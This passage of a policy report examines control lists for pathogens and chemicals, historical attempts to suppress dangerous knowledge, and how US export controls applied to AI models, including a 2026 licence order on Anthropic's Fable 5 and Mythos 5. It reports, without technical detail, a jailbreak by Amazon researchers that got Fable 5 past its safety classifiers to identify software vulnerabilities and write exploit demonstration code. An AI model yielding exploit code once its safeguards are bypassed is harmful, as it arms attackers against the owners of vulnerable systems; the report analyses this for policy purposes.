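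Millett and colleagues' best example of lists being too narrow is the bacterium *Bacillus cereus*. Most strains are of no concern, but in 2010 scientists identified one that causes a disease like anthrax. It had the properties that had put the anthrax bacterium on control lists, but it had a different species name. In 2016 the United States added it to its list of select agents, the pathogens and toxins that American laboratories need federal approval to hold. Many other lists still omitted it when Millett and colleagues wrote.

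That six-year delay came from the process of updating the list, and a faster process could have shortened it. Nobody was trying to evade the list, the strain occurred naturally, the findings were public, and the reason for listing it was unusually clear.

The American list covers two kinds of influenza A virus but omits others that may be as harmful, including one that has already caused a pandemic. Research to make that virus more dangerous would therefore not have required enhanced federal oversight under the rules that Millett and colleagues describe. Listing all influenza A viruses would fix this, but it would also cover many mild strains and burden the laboratories that study them.

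Similarly, many countries' export controls cover "SARS-related coronaviruses", a phrase that can include the virus that causes COVID-19. The controls could therefore restrict researchers' access to the virus when it was already spreading around the world and they urgently needed it to develop vaccines and treatments. The US Department of Commerce clarified whether its rule applied to the virus, but the Australia Group, an informal group of states that agrees on common export lists for chemical and biological items, had not done so for its own list.

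Weakened strains used in vaccines cause a smaller version of the same problem, because they belong to the same species as the dangerous strains they came from. American laboratories can apply to have such a strain excluded, but officials decide case by case and have no clear guidelines that would make some exclusions automatic.

Governments and companies have also used these lists for unintended purposes. The US policy on dual-use research, with its short list of experiments and organisms, is one example. In a 2009 survey, more than two-thirds of the life scientists who said their work had dual-use potential were doing work outside the policy's scope. Some of that work may not have needed oversight, because "dual-use potential" is a broad category and the scientists were judging their own projects. Still, the policy's scope is probably wrong if it excludes most of the work that scientists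 themselves flag.

Companies that make DNA to order have a harder problem, because they have to work out which organism each ordered sequence belongs to. The public databases they consult exist for scientists to exchange data, and some of the labels are misleading. A researcher might upload a harmless marker gene joined to a fragment of Ebola and label the whole record "Ebola". A customer who orders only the marker gene may then appear to be ordering part of the virus.

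Some engineered viruses don't belong to any one species. Scientists routinely combine parts of different viruses for gene therapies and vaccines, and under US guidance, certain combinations of listed and unlisted genes need "careful review" to determine whether the rules apply. For such work, Millett and colleagues would supplement species lists with databases of sequences of concern, which flag genetic sequences that may contribute to harm, whatever organism they come from.

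They want to keep taxonomic lists, which they call an excellent tool for controlling access to whole organisms. They say export officials need these lists, as do police where possessing a pathogen is a crime. This seems right, because a prosecutor has to prove that the defendant had a particular thing, and the defendant should have been able to find out beforehand that it was illegal. A species name serves both purposes better than a phrase such as "a potentially dangerous organism".

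Broad principles can cover things that lists miss, but people have had trouble applying them consistently. One US policy covers research that scientists can reasonably anticipate will create, transfer or use enhanced versions of potential pandemic pathogens, even if no list names the organism. Millett and colleagues report that such policies have led to ambiguity about scope and disagreement about what the text means in practice.

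Several of their proposed repairs are simple:

- Regulators could cite an organism's number in a standard database, which would make clear whether an entry for SARS-related coronaviruses includes the virus that causes COVID-19.
- They could say whether a list is exhaustive or only gives examples, and publish the criteria that put each organism on it.
- They could set triggers in advance, so that a pathogen joins the list automatically once evidence shows that it meets stated thresholds, and leaves when good vaccines or treatments arrive.

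Another proposal is to list organisms that are functionally equivalent to those already listed, which would have covered the anthrax-like strain. Millett and colleagues would limit this to whole organisms, because it is hard to say which gene makes an organism harmful. They also warn that regulators who explain why something is equivalent might publish a new way to cause harm.

Their paper is a commentary by nine specialists, one of whom heads biosecurity at a company that makes synthetic DNA. It documents failures well, but it doesn't estimate how often the lists have kept a pathogen from someone who wanted to misuse it. Such cases would be hard to find, as they are for chemicals, because people who fail to get a pathogen rarely disclose that they tried.

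### What the OPCW's experts concluded about AI

AI could add to the number of close chemical relatives of listed items that lists have to deal with. The OPCW's 15-member expert group on the subject worked through 2025. According to the OPCW report of March 2026, thousands of possible relatives of known warfare agents might be about as deadly, and current controls do not cover them. The cautious wording is justified because many of those chemicals may turn out to be less toxic than predicted, or impractical to make.

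The group also worries about precursors. Software can now propose a sequence of reactions for making a chosen molecule, and some of the proposed routes might use only ingredients that are not on any schedule. Controls on listed precursors help only if a weapon maker has to buy them. The group calls ways around the schedules "blind spots" and suggests that the OPCW use the same kind of software to find them first.

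The report also considers cases where the person who designs a chemical never handles it. In a cloud laboratory, customers send instructions over the internet and machines at the provider's site carry out the experiments. The report cites a study by RAND, an American research institute, that identified 15 organisations offering such services. Inspectors who track purchases of chemicals and equipment would see the laboratory's orders but might learn little about its customers. The group therefore places growing importance on checking who may use a platform and keeping records of the jobs they submit. A regulator can visit a cloud laboratory and impose duties on its owner, but cannot do the same for design software that people download and run at home.

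It is uncertain how soon this will matter. The group relied on published reviews and 26 presentations, and did not test what an untrained person could make with these tools. It says illicit production has historically required extensive tacit knowledge, as well as precursors, special equipment and supply chains. Software that plans a synthesis mainly reduces the need for knowledge. Automated laboratories could reduce some of the other obstacles, but the group says they are still mostly limited to advanced research settings.

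None of its 16 recommendations would add AI software to the schedules. The OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI, the report says, although it could contribute to certification standards and take part in wider discussions. Most of the measures against misuse involve watching suppliers and users:

- The OPCW should keep an up-to-date list of companies that offer AI tools for planning chemical synthesis, paying special attention to tools that the public can use without any check on identity.
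- It should draw up indicators of misuse that national authorities can recognise, such as unusual patterns of queries or someone making toxic chemicals without a legitimate context.
- It should monitor automated laboratories and run exercises to explore how people might really use them.
- It should build partnerships with AI developers, chemists, publishers and journals, many of whom may know little about the convention.

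The OPCW would use the list of companies to decide whom to talk to. The list would impose no duty on anyone, so it is a control list only in a loose sense. The indicators may be hard to use, because usually only the company that runs a tool can see what its users ask. Authorities would need that company's cooperation, and they would get no such signal from software running on a private computer.

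The recommendation that bears most directly on the schedules is to use AI to map chemicals similar to known warfare agents and predict their toxicity, their stability and how easily instruments could detect them. The OPCW could then prepare detectors and protective equipment before anyone used a new agent. It could also identify candidates for future amendments to the schedules, which were amended to cover Novichok agents only after an attack.

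Such a map would itself create an attention hazard. Adding a chemical from it to the schedules would mean publishing the chemical's identity, possibly before any weapon maker had thought of it. The OPCW might sometimes do better to prepare for a chemical quietly and leave it off the list, since the convention already bans the chemical as a weapon even if it is unlisted.

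## Historical cases: attempts to hold back published knowledge

Governments have also tried to withhold information that people can pass on without handing over any chemical or organism. Four well-documented attempts concerned the design of the hydrogen bomb, encryption software, two papers on bird flu and the files for 3D-printing a gun. The information eventually became public in all four cases, but the cases differ in how long that took and how much anyone could do with the information afterwards.

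### The hydrogen bomb article

American law treats information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone produces it, even if that person has never worked for the government. Lawyers call this the "born secret" rule. It rests on the Atomic Energy Act, which defines Restricted Data as "all data concerning" the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of plutonium and similar materials, or the use of those materials to produce energy. Information leaves the category only when officials declassify it.

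This is roughly class-wide scheduling for knowledge. Because Congress named a subject instead of particular facts, a bomb designer can't learn anything useful from the definition the way they could from a precise list of dangerous ideas. But the rule is so broad that people outside the weapons programme may not realise they are holding a secret.

In 1978 *The Progressive*, a left-wing American monthly, commissioned an article on nuclear secrecy from Howard Morland, a freelance journalist. Morland had taken five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry and had no security clearance. With the Department of Energy's permission, he spent six months visiting weapons plants and interviewing their employees, and pieced together how a hydrogen bomb works. A draft reached George Rathjens, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who for years had challenged his graduate students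 to design such a bomb, which none had managed to do. Rathjens urged the editors not to publish, and when they refused he sent the draft to the Department of Energy.

The government asked a federal court to stop publication of an article about the hydrogen bomb. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (Warren, 1979), the judge granted a preliminary injunction that March, although he believed it was the first order of its kind against a publication in the country's history. He found concepts in the article that he could not find in public sources. He worried that a medium-sized country might use them to avoid unproductive approaches and get its bomb sooner. He did not consider the article a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb takes a large, sophisticated industry and many skilled people.

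To show how much a missing idea can matter, Warren cited French physicists of the late 1930s who overlooked one step in their equation for a nuclear chain reaction, an error no nuclear physicist noticed for about a year. He also reasoned that a mistaken injunction could be corrected later, while mistakenly refusing one could lead to a nuclear war, which nobody could undo.

The injunction bound the magazine, but the information got out through other people. A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a report with details of weapon design on the library shelves at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory. The government replied that it had declassified the report by mistake, and Warren ruled that this did not put the contents in the public domain.

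The government also revealed information by suing. Scientists at Argonne National Laboratory complained to a senator that the government had tacitly confirmed in its court papers that Morland's design was substantially correct, which nobody could have learned from unclassified sources. A student newspaper in California printed their letter in full, despite a court order. Then Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who collected information about nuclear weapons as a hobby and had not seen Morland's article, described his own design in another letter to a senator and sent copies to several newspapers.

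A Wisconsin newspaper published Hansen's letter on 16 September 1979. The government dropped its case as moot about six months after the injunction began, and *The Progressive* ran the article in its November issue. No appeals court decided whether the born-secret rule could lawfully stop an outsider from publishing a design he had worked out himself.

The injunction failed because other people could supply the same information, and a court can only restrain the people it knows about. By the time officials found Hansen, he had already mailed his letters.

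### Evidence that nuclear secrecy worked for a time

American weapon designers had the key idea in 1951, and the design stayed out of general circulation for 28 years, until Morland's article. That is a long time for a secret shared among the staff of several laboratories. The staff had accepted a legal duty to keep it when they took their jobs, and officials knew who they were.

Grimes's leak rates suggest that such a record is possible but not inevitable. At his lowest rate, a secret shared by 1,000 people would have about a 90% chance of lasting 28 years, and one shared by 10,000 people would have about a one in three chance.

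The government could also control the press when a publisher cooperated. In 1950 officials objected to an article on the hydrogen bomb that the physicist Hans Bethe had written for *Scientific American*. The magazine stopped its presses, changed the text and burned the 3,000 copies it had already printed, which was possible because it still had all of them. In 1979 Bethe, as a witness for the government, told the court that he did not believe scientists outside the weapons programmes knew the concepts in Morland's draft.

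Secrecy may also have made it harder for newcomers to build a hydrogen bomb. Warren observed that only five countries had one about 26 years after the first American test. This is weak evidence on its own, because most countries also lacked the industry, and some may not have wanted the weapon. Spies had passed information from the wartime atomic bomb programme to the Soviet Union, so secrecy was least reliable against the rival with the most resources.

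The failure of Rathjens's students is more persuasive. They only had to design a bomb on paper, so the lack of a factory or plutonium can't explain why capable people failed year after year. The missing idea seems to have been a real obstacle, but not a very high one for someone who took another approach, since Morland got past it in six months by asking insiders.

### Encryption software

Encryption software scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s the US government classed it as a munition and required a licence to export it, partly because intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign messages. Putting a program on the internet counted as exporting it. Under these rules, Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, had to register as an arms dealer and get a licence before he could publish online an encryption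 program he had written.

By then the controls were already failing. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Officials could threaten Zimmermann, but they had no way to find or delete everyone else's copies.

Bernstein sued, arguing that the licence requirement violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech. A federal appeals court agreed in 1999, and lawyers have cited the decision for the idea that "code is speech". Krause (2026) reads it more narrowly in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, a later appeals ruling about gun files. The 1999 court distinguished source code, which programmers can read, from object code, which runs on a machine. It held that source code, as cryptographers use it, is expressive because they use it to state their ideas precisely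 and check one another's work. It expressed no opinion on object code. A dissenting judge thought that even source code was essentially a building tool.

The decision also never became a binding precedent, because the court withdrew it to rehear the case and then cancelled the rehearing as moot. In 2000 another appeals court ruled for Peter Junger, a professor who wanted to post encryption code he had written to show how computers work. It held that the First Amendment protects source code in general, but left a lower court to decide whether the export rules could stand anyway.

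Meanwhile, the government had relaxed the rules in stages between 1996 and 2000. The lawsuits contributed but probably don't fully explain the change. If Junger, a law professor, could write an encryption program for his students that was controlled as a munition, programmers in other countries could write their own. The controls therefore did little to keep encryption from foreigners, while American companies that wanted to sell it or use it for online trade still had to comply with them.

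Some of the old controls survive in the current regulation. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, encryption software freely available online can still be subject to export controls unless its source code meets certain conditions.

Encryption also differs from a bomb design because it protects the people who use it. When the controls failed, intelligence agencies lost some access to messages, but everyone who banked or shopped online gained security. The case is therefore useful for judging how quickly software spreads, but it is a poor guide to how much harm follows when a dangerous secret gets out.

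### The influenza papers

Warren recounts that during the *Progressive* case, the Federation of American Scientists suggested that genetic engineering might one day reveal means of destruction that nobody should publish. The group thought the people involved should settle such disputes among themselves, out of court. In 2011, scientists and officials tried roughly this approach.

The H5N1 bird flu virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. Ron Fouchier's team in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin and Tokyo each altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in influenza research. The US government had funded both teams. Fouchier described his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011 and submitted a paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka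 submitted his to *Nature*.

US officials asked an advisory board on biosecurity, the NSABB, to review the papers. In December the board recommended that the journals leave out the information needed to repeat the experiments. It judged that the benefits to science and public health did not justify the risk of misuse. The recommendation was unanimous, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* points out that the board could only advise, since it had no legal power over publication.

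*A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* describes the 60-day pause in this kind of research that began in January 2012, and the plan to publish the general findings and give the full methods to approved researchers. But the people with the best claim to the details were numerous and lived in many countries. Fouchier wanted laboratories that monitor bird flu to know which mutations to look for, so that affected countries could stamp out an outbreak early.

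In February 2012, after a meeting at the World Health Organization in Geneva, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication. The board then looked at revised versions of both papers and reversed its advice. According to *One Study, Two Paths*, the board's members now thought the research less dangerous than it had first seemed. Ken Berns, a board member, also gave a more practical reason: there was no good international system for sending the details to those who needed them, and no agency was willing to run one.

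*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May 2012. The Dutch government had more power than the American board because it could require Fouchier to get an export licence before sending his revised manuscript to *Science*. He applied for and received the licence, and the journal published the paper in June. A refusal would have had limited effect, since Kawaoka's similar findings were coming out anyway.

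Redaction failed mainly because nobody had built a system for sharing the missing details. Building one within a few weeks would have been difficult, because somebody would have had to decide which laboratories qualified, check them and keep track of the files. The board might have decided differently if such a system had already existed, but this is hard to know because its view of the danger had also changed.

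Fouchier also argued that withholding the methods was unnecessary. According to *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*, he accepted that terrorists might want to use a virus but thought this one would be far too difficult for them when much easier attacks were available. He had an obvious interest in publishing, but his point about difficulty is plausible for an untrained group. It is less reassuring about a state laboratory, or about a competent team that repeats the work and has an accident, which the board had also considered.

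### Files for printing a gun

In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas company, posted plans on its website that anyone with a 3D printer could use to make a single-shot plastic pistol called the Liberator. People downloaded the plans more than 100,000 times in two days before the State Department, relying on its arms export rules, told the company to take them down. The company complied, but deleting even 99.9% of the downloaded copies would have left about a hundred, and copies are still available on file-sharing sites.

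The company sued in 2015 and settled with the federal government in 2018. New Jersey's attorney general then ordered it to stop publishing the files to state residents. For a few months, the company mailed them to customers on memory sticks instead. In November 2018, New Jersey made it a crime to distribute such files to anyone in the state who is not a registered or licensed gun manufacturer.

Meanwhile, a January 2020 rule moved most ordinary firearms from the State Department's export list to the Commerce Department's. The Commerce Department's export rules exclude published information that anyone can freely obtain, an exclusion that also matters for openly released AI models. Files for printing guns would have qualified, so BIS, the department's export-control bureau, used the same rule to keep certain firearm files under control.

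The exception is narrow and depends on what a file does when someone puts it into a machine. Under the eCFR text, a file posted online stays controlled if it is in an electronic format "ready for insertion" into a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool, and it produces a complete firearm or its frame or receiver, the part that holds the working mechanism. A magazine article about gunsmithing would still count as published.

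Officials read it fairly broadly, however. Litigation delayed the change until 26 May 2021. International Trade Insights' *After 9th Circuit Mandate BIS Formally Assumes Jurisdiction Over 3D Printed Firearms* (2021) summarises the guidance BIS issued around then. Under that guidance, the type of file did not matter, as long as software could turn it into instructions for making a gun. Files already on the internet needed a licence to stay there, and none of the usual licence exceptions applied.

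New Jersey's law has survived so far. The company argued that the words "may be used" to program a printer were too vague, because one programmer may be able to use a file that another cannot. The appeals court disagreed. Krause found that the law covers a specific kind of file with a specific function, and that a jury can decide whether a given file has that function.

The court also rejected the company's free-speech claim, without deciding whether the gun files are speech. It held that the First Amendment can protect computer code, but not purely functional code, so anyone claiming protection must show how the code expresses something. The claim failed because the company's complaint lacked these facts and the company had declined a chance to add them.

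In August 2026, the company and a gun-rights group asked the Supreme Court to review the decision and decide whether the First Amendment covers communicative code automatically or only when there are further signs of expression (Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation, 2026). In September, the Court told New Jersey to respond (Edwards, 2026, *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*). It is also unclear whether AI model weights are speech, as Vagle (2026) notes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, so a ruling could matter beyond guns.

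These rules affect a publisher that has an address and wants to stay in business. Defense Distributed put its files back online in 2020 but now screens visitors and turns away people outside the United States and New Jersey residents without a federal firearms licence. The rules have had much less effect on whether people can get a design. Reason's *3D-Printed Guns Are Getting Good* (2026) describes how its reporter assembled two working guns in an afternoon, with an experienced hobbyist beside him. *Reason* is a libertarian magazine and sympathetic to the hobby, but the demonstration is concrete, and the guns were much more capable than the Liberator.

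Those guns contained metal parts that the builders had bought, which gives regulators something physical to control. A 2022 federal rule required background checks for buyers of gun-part kits. The Supreme Court upheld it in 2025, but a federal judge in Texas has since struck it down on constitutional grounds, according to Tom's Hardware's *Federal judge strikes down ATF 'ghost gun' rule for 3D printed parts*. Several states, including California and New York, are pursuing limits on 3D printers. Controls on objects have legal and practical problems too, but a shop can refuse to sell a part.

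### What separates the cases

| Information | Who held it when officials acted | Ease of copying | Independent rediscovery | What a user also needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen bomb design | Cleared staff for 28 years, then a magazine and its reviewers | Easy once in print | Rare until 1979, then two outsiders in the same year | Nuclear material, a large industry and expert staff |
| Encryption software | Users in many countries | Very easy | Common among programmers and academics | A computer |
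| H5N1 methods | Two research teams, journals and advisers | Easy | Two teams at about the same time | A laboratory, the virus and considerable skill |
| Gun files | People who had made more than 100,000 downloads | Very easy | Hobbyists keep producing new designs | A printer, and usually metal parts |

Ease of copying explains little of the difference in outcomes, because all four kinds of information were easy to copy once released. It matters more for how quickly officials had to act. They had months to argue about Morland's draft and the influenza papers, but after two days they were too late to contain the Liberator.

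The number of people who hold the knowledge is a better guide, but mainly when they are under some obligation to keep it secret. Far fewer people had seen Morland's draft than knew the design inside the weapons laboratories, yet the draft was harder to suppress. Laboratory staff had agreed to keep the secret and could lose their careers or their freedom if they didn't. Morland and Hansen had made no such agreement, and Morland refused a clearance during the case because accepting one would have restricted what he could publish.

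How long a secret lasts seems to depend most on how easily others can discover it independently. The hydrogen bomb design stayed secret while outsiders could not work it out, and the injunction ended within months once two of them had. Encryption controls had little chance of working because any competent programmer could write the software. A government that wants to hold back a finding should first ask how many other people are close to discovering it.

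However, governments usually want secrecy to prevent harm, and by that measure the need for materials better separates the successes from the failures. Morland's article has been public since 1979, but no rush of new countries with hydrogen bombs followed, because a reader still needs nuclear material and an industry to use it. Someone who downloads a gun file needs only a printer and some parts, and someone who downloads an encryption program needs nothing more. This conclusion rests mostly on one extreme case, the hydrogen bomb, which is the only one of the four items that requires resources on such a scale.

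The cases also make secrecy look less effective than it is, for the same reason that Grimes's leak rates may be too high. Court cases involve secrets that are getting out, and historians write about those that did. If a scientist found something dangerous in 1985 and chose to tell nobody, and no one has found it since, secrecy succeeded completely, but the case could not appear in the table.

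## How export-control law treats AI models, and the licence order of June 2026

The encryption and gun-file disputes both arose under American export rules, and in 2026 the US government used the same rules to require a licence for an AI model. Governments have a motive to control AI exports because rivals can use AI made in the United States to advance their own military and economic power (Cremean, 2026). Export lists already cover software and technical information, so in principle they could include a model. But officials wrote these rules with items like radars and blueprints in mind, and a model that can do many different tasks fits them badly.

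### Four tests for a model

A company that wants to send a model abroad first looks for a list entry that describes the model. If there is none, it checks whether the model is tied closely enough to another listed item. It also checks whether the model is already public, and whether the customer or the intended use requires a licence anyway. SIPRI examines how these tests apply to algorithms, training data and finished models, and finds that many states are unsure how to apply them.

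Few AI models match an entry on a control list directly. SIPRI suggests that states add sensitive kinds of AI, such as facial recognition, to the Wassenaar or EU lists, which implies that those lists currently cover little of it. However, the lists also cover software and information related to a listed item. Software is controlled if it is "specially designed or modified" for the item's development, production or use. Information is controlled as technology only if it is "required" for the item to reach the controlled performance levels or functions. The American definition of technology includes the word "models", but the law firm Mayer Brown points out on Mondaq that this wording goes back at least to 1996, well before today's AI models.

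Suppose a radar is on the list because it can track small targets beyond a certain range. An arms maker trains a model on its own radar recordings, and the radar can't reach that range without the model. The model is specially designed for a listed item and required for its controlled performance. According to SIPRI, arms makers often collect and label their own data, which makes such cases easier to recognise because the choice of data shows what the developer was trying to achieve.

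Suppose an engineer on the same project asks a general-purpose chatbot to check her calculations. Its developer built it for many kinds of task, so it isn't "specially designed" for radar. It probably isn't "required" either, since she could reach the same range with a textbook or a different chatbot. The more uses a model has, the harder it is to tie it to one listed item, so a model that could help with many dangerous projects may need no licence, while a narrow one that improves a single radar does.

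SIPRI partly accepts this result, because requiring a licence for every transfer of a widely useful model would seriously disrupt AI development and trade. The tests are also less predictable than their wording suggests, because some national authorities interpret "specially designed" more strictly than others. A model that needs a licence in one country may not need one in another.

Publishing a model takes it outside most export controls, however dangerous it is. SIPRI notes that software and information in the public domain are generally exempt, an exemption known in US law as the published exclusion. BIS made an exception to this exclusion for certain files for making guns, and could presumably make one for model weights. Without such an exception, a developer who posts weights for anyone to download usually needs no licence, although a developer who sends the same file privately to one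 foreign customer might.

Catch-all controls avoid the problem of versatility because they depend on the customer and the intended use. Under the international standards that SIPRI describes, they apply to unlisted software or technology destined for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their delivery systems, or for military use in a country under a UN arms embargo. They can cover a general-purpose model just as they can cover a pump, but only if somebody knows, or at least suspects, where it is going.

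American catch-all provisions also apply only to items that are "subject to" the export regulations, and published items are not. Officials therefore can't use these provisions to control openly released weights, even if they know that a hostile army is using them. For three kinds of model, the tests usually come out as follows:

| Test | Radar model trained by an arms maker | Hosted general-purpose model | Open-weight general-purpose model |
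|---|---|---|---|
| Does a list entry describe it? | Possibly | Rarely | Rarely |
| Is it specially designed or required for a listed item? | Probably | Usually not | Usually not |
| Are its weights published? | No | No | Yes, so most controls don't apply |
| Can a catch-all control apply? | Yes | Yes, if officials can identify a risky use or user | Not under American rules |

### The list entry for weights

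In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to close the gap with a list entry for model weights. Its Export Control Classification Number, the code that identifies an entry on the American list, was ECCN 4E091. It covered the weights of closed models whose training had used more than 10^26 computing operations. As an illustration, a data centre with 30,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would reach that figure in

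10^26 / (30,000 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 8.3 million seconds,

or a little over three months.

This threshold works much like the tonnage thresholds for chemicals. Developers know roughly how much computing power they have used, so they can tell before release whether they need a licence. But the amount of computing used is a poor guide to what a model can do. The threshold also becomes outdated as developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing.

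The entry excluded published weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, a forum post about the policy, objects that this left most open-source AI development outside the controls. An article in Just Security, an online journal of law and security, argues the opposite, that export controls on open models would be porous and ineffective and would disrupt innovation and American influence. It proposes instead to assess each model's risks and choose a suitable way to release it.

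The exclusion was probably hard to avoid, since officials can't enforce a licence requirement on a file that anyone can download. But it meant that a developer that would have needed a licence to send its weights to one company in a restricted country could have published them for everyone without one. That fits the aim of protecting open research, but not the aim of keeping a dangerous ability away from an adversary.

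The entry didn't last long enough to show how it would work in practice. In May 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the whole rule, which had also capped exports of advanced chips to many countries. Lawyers describe the rule's current status differently. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review essay, treats it as rescinded, while the Mondaq analysis refers to a policy of not enforcing it. The difference could matter because a later administration might find it easier to resume enforcing the rule than to write a new one. Either way, officials had no working list entry for weights when they decided to act against a particular model in June 2026.

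### Controlled information in a model's answers

A foreign army can benefit from a model without having its weights. Just Security gives the example of a user in a restricted country who tries to get an American model to write code for a missile guidance system or design an advanced radar part. Frontier models can probably already produce some information that is controlled under the arms or dual-use export regulations. A model that passes all four tests above might still give controlled technology to a foreigner in an answer.

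These rules suit an engineer who emails a blueprint, since she knows what she is sending and can find out who will receive it. A company that runs a chatbot sends millions of answers that no employee reads. To comply, it would have to recognise controlled information automatically, but whether information is controlled depends on context. A paragraph about missile guidance might be textbook material, which the exclusion for published information covers, or it might contain a detail that a missile designer needs. It is also unclear who would be responsible if the user disguised the request.

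Testing whether a model will reveal controlled information can itself result in an export. The developer has to prompt the model for the information, and if a foreign colleague in the United States reads the answer, the company may have made a "deemed export". American law treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) warn more generally in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* that export rules meant to prevent bioweapons may be increasing the risk of them, at a time when the main AI companies say their models often outperform human experts in biology.

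### The letter to Anthropic

The order of June 2026 concerned two models from Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude. Anthropic had already let selected security vendors, technology companies and the US government test one of them, Mythos, in a programme called Project Glasswing. According to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026), Mythos reportedly found flaws in widely used computer systems that human researchers had missed for decades.

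On 9 June Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners and Fable 5 to the public. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that both share one underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards. These include classifiers, smaller AI systems that block the model when a request or an answer looks dangerous. Amazon researchers then found a jailbreak, a way round the safeguards, that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

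After the government learned of Amazon's report, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. Its main requirement, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), was that Anthropic get a licence before sending either family of models to another country or providing them to a foreigner anywhere. Foreigners included Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, but not permanent residents.

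Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter, because officials use it to inform one company, without public consultation, that it now needs a licence. Lutnick cited two legal grounds. The first was a regulation that lets officials require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military-intelligence users in certain countries. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, says officials feared that such users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. The second was a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

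The regulation is a catch-all control, but Lutnick used it more like a control list. He named two products and required a licence for every foreign recipient, regardless of intended use.

Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. It had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Officials could withdraw the models within hours because Anthropic still held the weights, whereas the State Department never got back the gun files people had downloaded. But neither the government nor Anthropic could cut off only the people the government was worried about.

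Access returned in stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of permitted organisations, named in an annex, as well as to those organisations' foreign employees and its own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he kept the restrictions on Fable 5 and reserved the right to change the annex "at any time".

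In a third letter on 30 June, Lutnick told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence to export either family of models, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The licence requirement had lasted 18 days. Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July, as Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports.

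By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but which also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. The company also promised to address security risks, work with officials on standards for future releases and tell them about malicious activity. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, without defining either condition.

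### What the government knew, and what other models could do

The government's case begins with the fact that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. Anthropic says Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. If someone can remove Fable's safeguards, the public may have access to much the same abilities. An official who heard that Amazon's researchers had got round some of those safeguards three days after release had a reason to act before anyone knew how much the method could bypass. In the hydrogen bomb case, Warren similarly thought a mistaken injunction would be easier to correct than a mistaken publication.

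David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, has given the most detailed public defence of the order. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports him as saying that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the jailbreak, and that it made the model operable as a cyber weapon. He said officials then asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company refused. Sacks described the export control as a reluctant last resort.

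Anthropic disputes how serious the jailbreak was. In its own tests, several less capable models identified the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration of the exploit. The company says the technique exposed only routine defensive work, which Fable's classifiers normally block as a precaution. It also says officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak at the time of the order.

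Anthropic had an interest in reaching this conclusion, but its claim is specific enough for others to test. Anthropic also says that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, agreed that the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer suing over the order. Anthropic's argument seems stronger on the public evidence, but the government may have had information it couldn't publish, and officials had to decide before the later tests were available.

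If Anthropic is right about the other models, listing two products did little to withhold the ability that Amazon had reported. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* argues that an export control works only on something that exists in one place, though it accepts that a control can gain some time. It cites tests in which the UK's AI Security Institute had models attempt a simulated multi-step cyber-attack ten times each. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded twice, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview three times. A difference of one success in ten tries is almost no evidence of which model is better, and Mythos Preview predates Mythos 5. Still, the result makes it hard to claim that only the Mythos family has such abilities.

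On 18 June, four members of Congress asked whether the capability of concern was unique to one developer, whether the department had evaluated every model against the same standard, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the requirement lifted (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). A good list entry would have settled these questions in advance by describing the ability or technical feature that makes a model dangerous. The order named two products instead, so other companies couldn't tell from it whether their own models would be next.

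### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

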